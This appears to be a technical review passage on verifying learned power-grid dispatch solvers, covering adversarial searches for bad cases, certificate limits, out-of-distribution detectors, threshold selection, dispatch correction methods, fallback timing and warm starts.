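| Grid | Ordinary training: 5,000 test cases | Ordinary training: upper bound | Bound penalised: 5,000 test cases | Bound penalised: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 10 | 6,889 | 30 | 73 |
| 118 buses | 121 | 7,098 | 148 | 232 |
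| 300 buses | 380 | 17,185 | 370 | 1,720 |
| 793 buses | 75 | 382,000 | 76 | 466 |

On the 793-bus grid, the penalty reduced the upper bound on the worst violation by a factor of about 800, but the largest violation in the test cases did not fall. The original bound was 29 times the grid's total load, so most of the improvement probably came from making the neural network easier to analyse. The tighter bound is still useful because it places the worst violation between 76 and 466 MW, but these figures don't show whether the trained network is safer than before.

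The team proved that the penalised network has no line-flow violations on the 57-bus grid. This proof applies to the flows calculated from the predicted voltages, which don't exactly match the actual loads. On the 793-bus grid, the penalised network's average mismatch at individual loads was about 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power. With a mismatch of that size, the real flows could differ considerably from the certified ones.

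The team also trained networks that predict generator outputs and voltage setpoints and leave everything else to a power flow calculation. An operator can use these predictions directly, but the available tools can't carry bounds through the iterative power flow calculation, so the certificates cover only the predicted outputs and setpoints. On the 300-bus grid, one such network broke a line limit by 1.2 per unit in the ordinary test cases, and its certificate gives no bound on how much worse an overload could be.

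### Local searches for bad cases

A tester who only wants difficult cases can use a local search, which starts from one case and adjusts it until no small change makes the violation larger. This method can be used with the AC equations because it only has to find a bad case, not rule out worse ones.

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, looked for errors in a power flow surrogate adapted from CANOS. The surrogate had about 7.5 million trainable parameters and was trained on 48,600 PF∆ cases of an intact 14-bus grid. Parker kept the loads fixed and let the generators' outputs and voltage setpoints vary within their limits. The search included both the surrogate and the AC power flow equations and maximised the difference between their answers. It found errors of up to 0.08 per unit in voltage and 3.4 per unit in reactive power, or 340 Mvar on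 a 100 MVA base.

In other runs, Parker started from ten training cases and looked for the smallest change that would make the surrogate predict an acceptable voltage when the actual voltage was too low. A search succeeded if the surrogate predicted at least 0.94 per unit, the lower limit, while the equations gave 0.90 or less. Of 90 searches, 65 succeeded, each finding a dispatch that an operator relying on the surrogate would have accepted. Most of the successful searches changed only a few inputs, often two, and in one case changing a single voltage setpoint by 0.04 per unit was enough.

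AC power flow equations can have more than one solution, so a surrogate that disagrees with one solution isn't always wrong. Parker therefore also checked the power balance. The power-balance errors at the 92 points from both kinds of search were well above those in the training data, but on average less than half as large as in 200 ordinary test cases that included outages. This isn't a direct comparison, because the searches didn't maximise power imbalance, but it suggests that testers should include outages before spending much time searching the intact grid.

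The same approach could be used on a dispatch solver whose line flows can't be certified. The search would include both the solver and the power flow equations, and would maximise the overload on one line at a time.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, measured the harm that remains after operators respond. Their network chooses which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. The search looks for the inputs that force operators to disconnect the most customer demand, assuming they redispatch the generators as well as possible afterwards:

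$$
\max_{\text{inputs}}\ \min_{\text{redispatch}}\ \text{load disconnected}
$$

On grids with 14, 24 and 118 buses, this search always found worse cases than random sampling. Raising the loads alone might not have found them, because the network tends to keep lines in service when they supply growing demand. Someone testing dispatch solvers could use the same formulation to find overloads that operators couldn't correct by redispatch.

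### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one set of neural network weights, one grid model and one range of inputs. The proof that the three-bus solver is safe from 100 to 140 MW no longer holds if line 1-2 is out or the line limits change. If the solver takes prices as input, the proof also doesn't cover prices outside the proved range.

To cover outages for a solver that takes only loads as input, the tester has to repeat the last step of the search for each outage. The bounds on the units' inputs don't depend on the grid's topology, so the tester can reuse them. Venzke and colleagues' searches took 1.4 minutes on average, and at that rate a laptop would need between five and six hours for the 118-bus grid's 240 single outages. If the operator retrains the solver every day, the solver also needs a new certificate every day.

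Errors in the grid model can make a valid proof useless. If line 1-3's true reactance is 25% lower than the recorded value, the line takes 73% of generator 1's power instead of two-thirds, and carries 102 MW at a load of 140 MW. A DC certificate also does not cover voltages or losses.

The worst case may also be an input that never occurs, such as full demand in one suburb and minimum demand in the next. Chen and colleagues exclude many of these combinations by tying the loads to a common factor. The search range can also contain loads that no dispatch can serve. If the tester lets the three-bus load rise to 185 MW, the search returns 185 MW, where even a perfect solver would fail. Adding a second dispatch to the program, and requiring that dispatch to be feasible, limits the search to loads of at most 180 MW.

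### Choosing a method

| Method | What the tester gets | Published running times |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | An estimate of how often the solver fails, and some failing cases | Depends on the number of cases |
| Local search | Severe failing cases, with no proof that they are the worst | 5 to 86 seconds for DC cost gaps on 300 and 1,354 buses (Chen and colleagues) |
| Upper bound | A limit on the worst violation, often far too high | Stopped after 100 to 300 seconds for AC grids with 57 to 793 buses |
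| Exact proof | The worst case and a proof that nothing is worse | Minutes for DC violations on up to 300 buses (Venzke and colleagues); over six hours for DC cost gaps on 1,354 buses |

Sampling should come first because it is the only one of these methods that estimates how often a solver fails. Local search is worth running on every solver, starting from the sampled cases closest to a limit and from several random points, since each run can get stuck at a different local maximum.

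Exact proof is practical for DC solvers on small and medium grids, or on larger grids with a narrow operating range. Upper bounds are worth calculating when an exact search takes too long or when a vendor claims that a solver never breaks a limit. A bound below the limit proves the claim, but a bound above it is inconclusive without an actual failing case. If the bound stays high even over a very narrow range, the calculation method is probably too crude.

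Each case found by a search still needs a power flow check and a reference solution. The tester should then compare the loads with operating records and keep the plausible cases for testing future versions of the solver. The feasibility rate should exclude all cases found by the search, because the search looks for cases where the solver performs badly.

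## Detecting conditions the solver was not trained for

Even after a thorough search for bad cases, an operator will eventually give a learned solver a case that nobody tested. A detector compares current conditions with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The operator can then switch to the fallback, usually the reference solver or the last accepted dispatch.

### What the operator already knows

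Many changes can be detected without statistics. The operator's systems normally record which lines and generators are in service, the current line limits and the generators' offers. These records often include hidden changes, which are missing from the solver's inputs. Before each dispatch, a program can compare the records with the operating range and reject the learned solver's answer if, for example, a line is out that was in service in every test. On the three-bus grid, this rule detects the outage of line 1-2.

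Exact matching works less well for generators. In the French grid simulation described earlier, each combination of running generators occurred for only 1.6 hours of the year on average, so a rule that accepts only combinations from the training data could reject many safe dispatches. For prices, the program should compare the generators' cost order and the load jointly against the training data. The three-bus solver that receives prices failed at a load and a price that had each appeared in training, but never together.

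An operator could also accept new topologies that are similar enough to the old ones. Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment*, tried this for a related task, predicting whether a 68-bus grid would remain secure after a fault. They describe each topology by its singular values σ, a list of *n* numbers calculated from a matrix and sorted by size. The distance between topologies 1 and 2 is:

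$$
\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\sigma_{1i}-\sigma_{2i})^2}
$$

Za'ter and colleagues propose retraining the model if a new topology's average distance from the training topologies exceeds 16. They chose this threshold by comparing distances with the model's scores, but only one of their 22 test topologies was absent from training, and they had picked it to be very different. This is too little evidence for a threshold that has to separate harmless outages from harmful ones.

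The measure can also miss differences that matter for dispatch. On the three-bus grid, the lines have identical electrical properties, so the network matrix has the same singular values whichever line is out. But at a load of 140 MW, losing line 1-2 requires a new dispatch, while losing line 1-3 leaves no feasible dispatch.

### Unusual combinations of loads

Loads are harder to check because they never repeat exactly. The simplest method compares each load with its range in the training data, but false alarms become more common as the number of loads grows. If each of 99 independent loads stays within its range 99.9% of the time, at least one will be outside its range in 9.4% of ordinary cases.

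Checking each input against its own training range also misses unusual combinations. Suppose the 118-bus training data vary each load independently by up to 20% from the snapshot. If every load is 10% above the snapshot, each load is within its range, but total demand is about six standard deviations above its training average. Range checks on total and regional demand would catch this.

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how loads normally move together:

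$$
d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}
$$

Here *x* is the list of current loads and μ is their average in the training data. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each load varies and how closely it follows the others. Suppose two loads each average 100 MW, with a standard deviation of 10 MW and a correlation of 0.9:

$$
\mu=\begin{pmatrix}100\\100\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}100&90\\90&100\end{pmatrix}
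$$

If both loads are 115 MW, the distance is 1.5. If one is 115 MW and the other is 85 MW, the distance is 6.7, even though each load is still only 1.5 standard deviations from its average. For normally distributed loads, only 1% of training cases would have a distance above 3.0, so the second pair is very unusual. Distances grow with the number of loads, so the tester should set the threshold using the distances of held-out ordinary cases from the same grid.

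The formula fails if some loads always moved in exact proportion in the training data, because Σ then has no inverse. A common remedy is to use the pseudoinverse instead, as in *Two-stage Residual Learning for Modelling Strength-Informed Optimisation of Thermal Systems* (2026), a study of thermal plants. The pseudoinverse ignores any change in a direction in which the training data never varied, which is a serious flaw for detection. If the two loads had always been equal in training, the pair of 115 and 85 MW would have a distance of zero, even though the solver was never trained on unequal loads. The program therefore needs a separate check that such exact relations still hold.

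The distance also assumes that the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If the data form a summer cluster and a winter cluster, a case halfway between them can have a distance near zero even though no training case is near it. Za'ter and colleagues avoid this by averaging the Mahalanobis distances from the current case to its 50 nearest training cases. They give the result to the operator as a confidence level, but don't report whether predictions with low confidence were wrong more often.

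*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) leaves on-off inputs out of the distance because a covariance is not meaningful for values that are only 0 or 1. Line and generator statuses in a dispatch solver are also on-off inputs, so they belong in the direct comparison with records.

An autoencoder is an alternative when the relations between inputs are not linear. It is a neural network trained on ordinary data to compress its input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. It usually reconstructs unusual data badly, so a large reconstruction error can trigger an alarm. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) used this method to detect manipulated grid measurements and set the alarm threshold at a chosen percentile of the errors on held-out ordinary data. The chosen percentile determines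 the false alarm rate in ordinary conditions, but not the share of unsafe dispatches that the detector catches.

### Disagreement among models

Another detector uses several models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where training cases are plentiful and often diverge far from the training data, so the spread of their answers can serve as a warning.

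Models trained on the same data can share a mistake. On the three-bus grid, five networks trained on loads from 100 to 140 MW could all learn to assign the whole load to generator 1 and still do so at 165 MW. They would then agree on a dispatch that overloads line 1-3 by 10%. Models can also disagree when every answer is safe. If the generators' prices are almost equal and the load is 140 MW, one model might return 140 and 0 MW and another 90 and 50 MW. Both dispatches are feasible and cost nearly the same.

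A Bayesian neural network gives a similar measure of uncertainty from a single model, because each of its weights is a probability distribution. *PowerModels-ACOPF-AI* (Dhamala, Tabarez and Pandey, 2026) used one to predict AC dispatches and monitored how often the reference solution fell within two standard deviations of the prediction. If this share, called coverage, drops below 90% for any generator output, the method solves new cases in the affected range and retrains the model.

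They tested the method on a 30-bus grid with six generators. They generated the training data by multiplying randomly chosen loads by factors between 0.2 and 1.4, and raised the upper limit to 1.6 for the shifted test. For reactive output at bus 23, coverage fell from 96.3% to 84.2%, which triggered retraining. After retraining, coverage was 97.4% on new cases from the wider range. Coverage for the other 11 outputs stayed above 90% throughout, with a low of 90.4%.

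Coverage measures whether the model's stated uncertainty is accurate, and Dhamala and colleagues did not test it against limit violations. A model with very wide uncertainty bands could have high coverage and still return unsafe dispatches. Calculating coverage also requires reference solutions, so the method can't screen a new dispatch until the reference solver has solved that case. It also excludes cases the reference solver can't solve, which were 4,377 of 12,000 in the original data.

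*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) checks a predicted dispatch without a reference solution. Its model predicts a feasible dispatch and a set of prices for the constraints, and the prices give a lower bound on the minimum cost. The program accepts the dispatch if its cost exceeds this bound by less than a chosen tolerance, and otherwise calls a conventional solver. An accepted dispatch is therefore proven to be within that tolerance of the minimum cost, but only for the problem described in the operator's data. If those data omit an outage, the proof does not apply to the actual network.

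### Binding limits that never occurred in training

The correct dispatch changes direction where a new combination of limits starts to bind, so an unfamiliar combination is a more relevant warning than an unfamiliar load. Misra, Roald and Ng (2018), in *Learning for Constrained Optimization*, show how to estimate the chance of meeting one. After solving *M* sampled cases, they solve another *W* cases and calculate the rate of discovery:

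$$
R=\frac1W\sum_{i=1}^{W}X_i
$$

*X* is 1 if the case has a combination that did not occur in the first *M* cases, and 0 otherwise. With the settings used in the tests, sampling stops once *R* falls below 1%, which gives 99% confidence that new cases have an unseen combination less than 5% of the time. This takes at least 13,259 additional cases.

Misra and colleagues applied the method to 15 DC grids, with independent load changes that were either normally distributed (standard deviation 3%) or uniform (up to 9% either way). These are some of the results:

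| Grid | Combinations, normal loads | Rate of discovery, normal loads | Combinations, uniform loads | Rate of discovery, uniform loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 2 | 0% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 300 buses | 24 | 0.7% | 293 | 1.0% |
| 1,951 buses | 5 | 0.7% | 11 | 0.8% |
| 240 buses | 2,993 | 8.0% | 2,993 | 8.0% |

The 240-bus grid still had an 8% rate of discovery after 22,000 samples. *Statistical Learning For DC Optimal Power Flow* (2018) reported a rate of about 15% for the same grid in an earlier test with a smaller window. Misra and colleagues attribute the high number of combinations to the way the grid's model was simplified from a larger network. The published figures for this grid are identical for the two load distributions, which may be a copying error.

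The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the samples. On the 300-bus grid, replacing the normal load distribution with a somewhat wider uniform one increased the number of combinations from 24 to 293. A model trained on the narrower distribution could therefore face many new combinations after a modest shift in loads, even if it had passed the 5% test.

To use this as an alarm for a single case, the operator needs to know which limits bind in that case. Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025) say in *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies* that finding these limits without solving the problem is still an open question. They train a second neural network to predict whether each limit binds, but this network can fail under the same shift as the dispatch solver. The classifier in *Learning for DC-OPF* (2019) chooses only from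 combinations it has already learned, so it can't identify a new one.

DC-OPF allows an exact but slower test. Misra and colleagues describe solving a small problem for each known combination, using only the limits in that combination, and checking each answer against all the limits. Leaving out limits cannot raise the minimum cost, so an answer that passes is optimal. If every answer fails, none of the known combinations applies.

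On the three-bus grid, the only known combination is generator 2 at its minimum of zero. At a load of 165 MW, the small problem assigns 165 MW to generator 1 and 0 MW to generator 2. This overloads line 1-3, so the test raises an alarm. The test also catches the outage of line 1-2 at a load of 140 MW, but only if it uses the new network data. With the old data, the calculated flow on line 1-3 is 93 MW and the test raises no alarm.

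### Why unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

No detector that examines only the solver's inputs can reliably detect a hidden change. In the three-bus outage example, the solver's only input is the load, which is 140 MW both before and after line 1-2 goes out. A range check, a Mahalanobis distance or an autoencoder therefore gives the same result both times, although the correct dispatch changes. The level of disagreement among a group of models given the same input would also stay the same.

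Measured line flows can reveal an outage that is missing from the operator's records. At a load of 90 MW, the meter on line 1-3 reads 90 MW instead of 60 MW if line 1-2 is out. The dispatch is still safe at that load, so the operator has time to correct the network data before demand rises.

Even without a hidden change, distance from the training data is an imperfect measure of danger:

| Load and network | Load within the training range? | Solver's dispatch |
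|---|---|---|
| 90 MW, intact | No | Safe |
| 145 MW, intact | No | Safe |
| 165 MW, intact | No | Line 1-3 overloaded by 10% |
| 140 MW, line 1-2 out | Yes | Line 1-3 overloaded by 40% |

Research on other detectors and solvers supports this. According to the nuclear study, a small distance cannot rule out a large error. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, distinguishes an unfamiliar input from a wrong prediction and notes that uncertainty estimates can also get much worse under a shift. Li and colleagues describe an earlier method that chose training cases by how far the loads had moved. It performed well on average but left some large errors, which they attribute to the method ignoring the structure of the OPF problem.

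A power flow calculation with current network data tests a dispatch more directly than a detector does. A detector is still useful for finding dispatches that are safe but expensive, and for showing when a model needs retraining.

### Monitoring for drift

Conditions can also drift from the training data too slowly for any single case to trigger an alarm. Suppose a new data centre adds 15 MW to a load that averaged 100 MW with a standard deviation of 10 MW. A typical new value is only 1.5 standard deviations above the old average, but a weekly average of 115 MW clearly indicates a change.

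*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, recommends monitoring the inputs, the model's outputs and its performance over time. For a dispatch solver, a weekly comparison with the training data could include:

- the average and spread of each load, and the correlations between loads
- the share of cases whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds the alarm threshold
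- the share of solved cases with a combination of binding limits that was absent from training
- the feasibility rate and cost gap on a sample of cases that the reference solver has also solved

Five-minute dispatch produces 2,016 cases a week. If 1% of the training cases exceeded the threshold, about 20 alarms a week are normal, and 120 would suggest that conditions have drifted from the training data. But consecutive cases are similar, so one unusual afternoon can produce dozens of alarms. The comparison should use training data from the same season, because otherwise a heatwave can look like a lasting change. A weekly count can hide brief excursions, so each case must still be checked individually.

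The reference solver's sample needs to be large enough to estimate coverage reliably. With 100 independent cases, Dhamala and colleagues' 90% rule would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time if true coverage were still 95%, and would miss a drop to 84% about 6% of the time. Solving every five-minute case provides 100 cases in just over eight hours, but they would be far from independent, so the real error rates would probably be higher.

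After retraining, the operator has to recalculate the averages, covariances and thresholds from the new training data. Otherwise, the detector will keep flagging conditions that the new model was trained on.

### Testing a detector and setting its threshold

Published tests of detectors against actual limit violations in dispatch are hard to find. Neither Dhamala and colleagues nor Za'ter and colleagues report what share of unsafe dispatches their warnings would catch, or how many safe ones they would reject. A tester will probably have to measure both:

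1. Run the learned solver on ordinary and shifted test cases, and use power flow calculations to label each dispatch safe or unsafe.
2. Calculate the detector's score for every case.
3. For several thresholds, count the unsafe dispatches that the detector misses and the safe ones that it rejects.
4. Weight the cases by how often their conditions occur in operation, then choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost.
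5. Repeat the count on cases that played no part in choosing the threshold.

This example uses invented numbers. Out of 10,000 dispatches, weighted to match normal operation, 200 are unsafe and 9,800 are safe. Rejecting a safe dispatch costs $50 for the extra solve and delay. Accepting an unsafe one costs $2,000 in one scenario and $20,000 in the other.

| Alarm if the distance exceeds | Unsafe dispatches missed | Safe dispatches rejected | Total cost, $2,000 per miss | Total cost, $20,000 per miss |
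|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 (5%) | 2,940 (30%) | $167,000 | $347,000 |
| 3 | 30 (15%) | 490 (5%) | $84,500 | $624,500 |
| 4 | 70 (35%) | 98 (1%) | $144,900 | $1,404,900 |
| 5 | 120 (60%) | 10 (0.1%) | $240,500 | $2,400,500 |

The best threshold is 3 if a miss costs $2,000 and 2 if it costs $20,000. At a threshold of 3, the detector rejects only 5% of safe dispatches, but about three-quarters of its alarms are false because safe dispatches far outnumber unsafe ones. Rejecting every dispatch would cost $490,000. If a miss costs more than about $34,000, rejecting everything costs less than using any threshold in the table, so the operator should not rely on this detector alone.

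Standard scores can lead to a different choice. Za'ter and colleagues evaluate their security classifier with the F2 score, which gives missed alarms more weight than false ones. Written in terms of counts, it is:

$$
F_2=\frac{5\times\text{caught}}{5\times\text{caught}+4\times\text{missed}+\text{false alarms}}
$$

The F2 score therefore counts a miss four times as much as a false alarm, whereas in the invented example a miss costs 40 or 400 times as much. The score is highest at a threshold of 4 (0.63, compared with 0.58 at a threshold of 3). An operator who used it to choose the threshold would miss 70 unsafe dispatches instead of 30.

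The tester should also report misses separately for each kind of change. Suppose ten of the 200 unsafe dispatches follow outages that are absent from the detector's inputs. The detector can catch these only if the loads are also unusual, so at a threshold of 3 it might miss nine of them. Lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms, while checking directly against the outage records could catch all ten.

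## Checking, correcting and replacing an unsafe dispatch

Before using a learned dispatch, the operator can run a power flow calculation and compare the results with the grid's present limits. If the dispatch fails this check, a program can correct it, or reject it and use the fallback. Some correction methods guarantee a safe dispatch whenever one exists, while others only make one more likely.

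### Projection onto the limits

Projection replaces the predicted dispatch with the closest one that satisfies every limit. In the DC model, the program solves this problem, in which *p* with a hat is the prediction and the other symbols are those of DC-OPF:

$$
\min_{p}\ \tfrac12\lVert p-\hat p\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \textstyle\sum p=\sum d,\qquad p^{\min}\le p\le p^{\max},\qquad -\bar f\le S(p-d)\le\bar f
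$$

The projection problem is convex, so a standard solver either finds the closest feasible dispatch or proves that none exists. On the intact three-bus grid at a load of 165 MW, projection changes the prediction from 165 and 0 MW to 135 and 30 MW, which is also the cheapest feasible dispatch at the original prices. If generator 1's price rises to $50, projection still returns 135 and 30 MW, because the problem contains no prices. That dispatch costs $7,950 an hour, 6% more than the cheapest feasible dispatch of 90 and 75 MW.

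DC projection enforces the same limits as DC-OPF and differs only in what it minimises, so a tester should time the reference DC-OPF solver on the same cases. If DC-OPF takes no longer than projection, it is the better choice because it also minimises cost.

AC projection has weaker guarantees. The set of feasible AC dispatches isn't convex and can consist of separate pieces, so a solver may stop at a point that isn't the closest, or find no feasible point at all. Bhan, Yang and colleagues prove in *GridSFM* (2026) that the projection is unique and lands on the right piece if the prediction is close enough to a local optimum. How close it must be depends on the network and on which limits bind at that optimum. An operator doesn't know the optimum before solving the case, so they can't use the theorem to certify a particular prediction.

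### Generators at their reactive limits

Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes a narrower correction that deals only with reactive power. If a generator exceeds its reactive limit, the correction fixes its reactive output at that limit and repeats the power flow calculation, for several rounds if necessary.

Real generators behave in much the same way, so this step mainly makes the check more realistic. It keeps the adjusted generators within their reactive limits but doesn't keep voltages or line flows within theirs. Suppose a generator needs 70 Mvar to hold its bus at 0.95 per unit but can supply only 50 Mvar. Capping its output at 50 Mvar removes the reactive power violation, but if each missing Mvar lowers the voltage by 0.001 per unit, the voltage falls to 0.93, below a limit of 0.94.

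### Correction with power flow feedback

Afrin and Ardakanian use the violations found by the check to correct the dispatch. Their program, which they call a filter, works with any solver that produces generator outputs and voltage setpoints:

1. Run a power flow calculation for the current setpoints. If it doesn't converge, report failure.
2. Check every generator, voltage and line. If all are within their limits, return the dispatch.
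3. Combine the violations into one number, ψ, the square root of the sum of their squares.
4. Calculate how ψ responds to each setpoint, and change the setpoints to reduce it.
5. Return to step 1, or report failure after 40 power flow calculations.

The change in step 4 is:

$$
\Delta u=-\frac{\psi}{\lVert W\nabla\psi\rVert^2}\,W^2\,\nabla\psi
$$

Here *u* is the list of setpoints, ∇ψ measures how ψ changes with each one, and *W* puts megawatts and voltages on a common scale. If ψ were linear in *u*, this step would reduce it to zero. The power flow calculation already provides most of what is needed to compute ∇ψ, so step 4 requires no extra power flow.

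If generator 1 is the slack generator on the three-bus grid at 165 MW, generator 2's output is the only setpoint. Line 1-3 is 10 MW over its limit, and each additional megawatt from generator 2 reduces the line's flow by a third of a megawatt. The filter therefore raises generator 2's output by 30 MW, which gives the safe dispatch of 135 MW from generator 1 and 30 MW from generator 2 in one step. On an AC grid, the filter may need several steps because the response isn't linear and removing one violation can cause another.

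Afrin and Ardakanian tested the filter on the IEEE 14-bus grid, with the three solvers and five load scenarios described earlier. Of the 15,000 dispatches, 6,688 failed the check before correction, all but four of them in the stressed scenarios. The filter corrected every one, so all three solvers reached 100% in every scenario. In extreme weather, the feasibility rate rose from 0% to 100% for DeepOPF and the physics-informed network, while FSNet's was already 100%. The average times and costs over all five scenarios were:

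| Measure | DeepOPF | Physics-informed network | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case, before and after | 33 and 70 ms | 29 and 68 ms | 64 and 64 ms |
| Cost compared with one conventional run, before and after | +2% and −4% | 0% and −6% | +2% and +2% |
| Cost compared with the best of five runs, before and after | +2% and +4% | 0% and +1% | +10% and +10% |

A single conventional run took 220 ms and five runs took 3,411 ms. The costs before and after correction can cover different cases, so they aren't directly comparable.

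Dividing the extra time by the number of corrected dispatches gives roughly 40 to 70 ms per correction. That suggests each correction takes only a few steps, although Afrin and Ardakanian don't report how many. If one power flow calculation takes about 25 ms, a correction that uses the whole budget of 40 would take about a second, more than four times as long as the conventional solver.

The result shows that feedback can correct dispatches that failed under large load shifts, but only on one small grid. The experiment didn't include topology changes. It also doesn't show which limits the dispatches had broken, so it is unclear how well the filter removes line overloads. Afrin and Ardakanian give no guarantee that the filter will find a feasible dispatch, even where one exists. The filter doesn't account for cost and runs only after a failed check, so it would leave a safe but expensive dispatch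 unchanged.

*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* offers a stronger guarantee for distribution grids. At each step, a neural network receives measured or calculated voltages and currents and predicts the next change in the setpoints. The team derives an upper bound on violations of the limits. If a developer tightens the limits by that amount during training, the setpoints stay feasible even if the procedure stops early. They also converge to the neighbourhood of a local optimum. The team tested the method on a 93-node distribution grid, so its performance on a large transmission grid remains unknown.

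### Adapting a model during use

*Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates* corrects the model that checks a dispatch. For each new case, the surrogate predicts the voltages, and the program calculates how far they are from balancing power at every bus. It then changes a small subset of the surrogate's weights over a few steps to reduce this loss:

$$
\text{loss}=\sum_i\left(\Delta P_i^2+\Delta Q_i^2\right)+\lambda\times\text{squared limit violations}
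$$

Δ*P* and Δ*Q* are the active and reactive imbalances at bus *i*. The program needs no solved examples because the network equations provide the error.

For one of the two surrogates tested, adaptation reduced the root-mean-square active power imbalance from 1.67 to 0.05 on a 118-bus grid and from 9.4 to 1.1 on a 300-bus grid. If these figures are in per unit on a 100 MW base, the remaining imbalance on the larger grid is about 110 MW per bus. With adaptation, the total time on the 300-bus grid was 18 ms, compared with 30 ms for a Newton-Raphson calculation. For an operator checking a single dispatch, the surrogate would therefore be 12 ms faster but much less accurate than Newton-Raphson.

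The limit term in the loss is also a problem for safety checks. A fixed dispatch determines the flows, so the surrogate should predict any real overload. Suppose the true flow on line 1-3 is 110 MW and the limit is 100 MW. A model that minimises the sum of the squared flow error and the squared overload predicts 105 MW, which understates the overload by half. A surrogate used for checking should therefore adapt only to the network equations. Penalties for broken limits make more sense for a dispatch solver, which can change its dispatch to remove an overload.

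### Corrections that use old network data

All these corrections need the current topology and limits. Suppose line 1-2 is out but the operator's data still list it as in service. At a load of 140 MW, the power flow check misses the overload on line 1-3. At 165 MW, it finds an overload, but both projection and the filter return 135 and 30 MW. Line 1-3 then carries 135 MW, 35% above its limit. The reference solver returns the same dispatch if it uses the same data, so falling back to it doesn't help either.

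Measured flows can reveal the error, but correcting the dispatch still requires knowing how flows respond to changes in dispatch. Suppose the operator uses measured flows in the filter's formula but calculates those responses from the old topology. At a load of 140 MW, line 1-3 is 40 MW over its limit. The filter calculates that generator 2 must produce 120 MW to remove this overload, although 40 MW would be enough. Line 2-3 then carries 120 MW against a limit of 80 MW, and the next step reduces generator 2 to zero again. The dispatch alternates between the two overloads indefinitely. Smaller steps could prevent this, but the grid would remain overloaded until they had taken effect.

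A tester should include cases in which the network data arrive late or contain an error. In these cases, the correction program should use the outdated or incorrect data, while the final power flow check uses the true network. Giving both programs the true network would test only the correction method and miss failures caused by the data.

### Fallback and the deadline

If the fallback is the last accepted dispatch, the operator has to check it again, because conditions may have changed since it passed. Using the reference solver as the fallback takes extra time whenever a dispatch is rejected.

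Suppose the learned solver and its check take time *L*, the reference solver takes time *R*, and a share *q* of cases falls back. The average time is *L* + *qR*, which is shorter than using the reference solver every time only if:

$$
q<1-\frac{L}{R}
$$

DeepOPF takes 33 ms and the reference solver takes 220 ms, so running DeepOPF first saves time on average only if the share of rejected cases, *q*, stays below 85%. A rejected case takes 253 ms, 15% longer than going straight to the reference solver.

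Rejections tend to come together, as DeepOPF's results show. The following averages assume that each solver takes the same time in every scenario and that there is no correction step before the fallback:

| Scenario | Cases that fall back | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loads | 0% | 33 ms |
| Heavy load | 21% | 79 ms |
| Geographic shift | 49% | 141 ms |
| Extreme weather or light load | 100% | 253 ms |

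If 95% of the year's cases are ordinary and 5% involve extreme weather, the average time is 44 ms, a fifth of the reference solver's. But during extreme weather, every case takes longer than it would without the learned solver.

A deadline can allow far fewer fallbacks than the 85% threshold does. Suppose an operator has one minute to solve 1,000 possible scenarios in sequence. The learned solver takes 33 seconds, which leaves time to solve about 12% of the scenarios again with the reference solver. If a storm causes all 1,000 to fall back, the batch takes more than four minutes.

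The reference solver can also become slower under stress. On a 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid, Bhan and colleagues measured a solve time of 24 seconds at an ordinary load and 83 seconds after the load rose by less than 10%. A fallback that meets a one-minute deadline on an ordinary day could therefore miss it when load is high. The tester should time the whole process, including the check, any correction and the fallback, on stressed cases and report the slowest times as well as the average.

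Starting both solvers at the same time would avoid the extra delay after a rejection, but it would mean running a full conventional solve in every case. The operator also needs a plan for when the reference solver fails or runs late, such as rechecking the last accepted dispatch and alerting staff to redispatch by hand.

Running the filter before the fallback saves time on average only if the filter succeeds often enough. For DeepOPF, a successful correction took about 68 ms. If a failed attempt took the same time, the filter would have to correct at least 31% of rejected cases. If a failed attempt used all 40 power flow calculations at 25 ms each, the required rate would rise to 87%. Limiting the filter to five calculations would lower that rate to 45%, but the filter would then correct fewer cases.

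### Whether a solver that always needs repair saves time

When a conventional solver has to finish every case, the usual argument for also using a learned solver is that the conventional solver finishes sooner if it starts from a good prediction. This is known as a warm start. The conventional solver still enforces every limit, so a bad prediction slows the solver down but does not make the final dispatch unsafe, provided that the solver converges.

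A good prediction of the dispatch can still be a poor starting point. Most conventional AC solvers use an interior-point method, which adds a barrier to the cost to keep early steps away from the limits:

$$
\min_x\ C(x)-\mu\sum_i\left[\ln(x_i-l_i)+\ln(u_i-x_i)\right]
$$

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits on each variable, and the solver gradually reduces the barrier weight μ towards zero. The barrier is infinite at a limit, and the optimum usually lies at one. To restart there efficiently, the solver also needs prices for the limits and network equations. A limit's price is how much the cost would fall if the limit were relaxed by one unit. On the three-bus grid at 165 MW, the price of line 1-3's limit is $60 an hour per megawatt.

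Suri, Hilmarsson and Bose (2026), in *WARP*, measured the value of each piece of information on 50 test cases for a 118-bus grid:

| Starting information | Average iterations |
|---|---|
| Solver's default, midway between the limits | 22.6 |
| Exact optimum without prices | 23.7 |
| Exact optimum and prices for the network equations | 12.4 |
| The same, with prices for the limits | 4.7 |
| The same, with the final barrier weight | 3.3 |
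| Learned prediction without prices | 21.1 |
| Learned prediction of everything | 5.4 |

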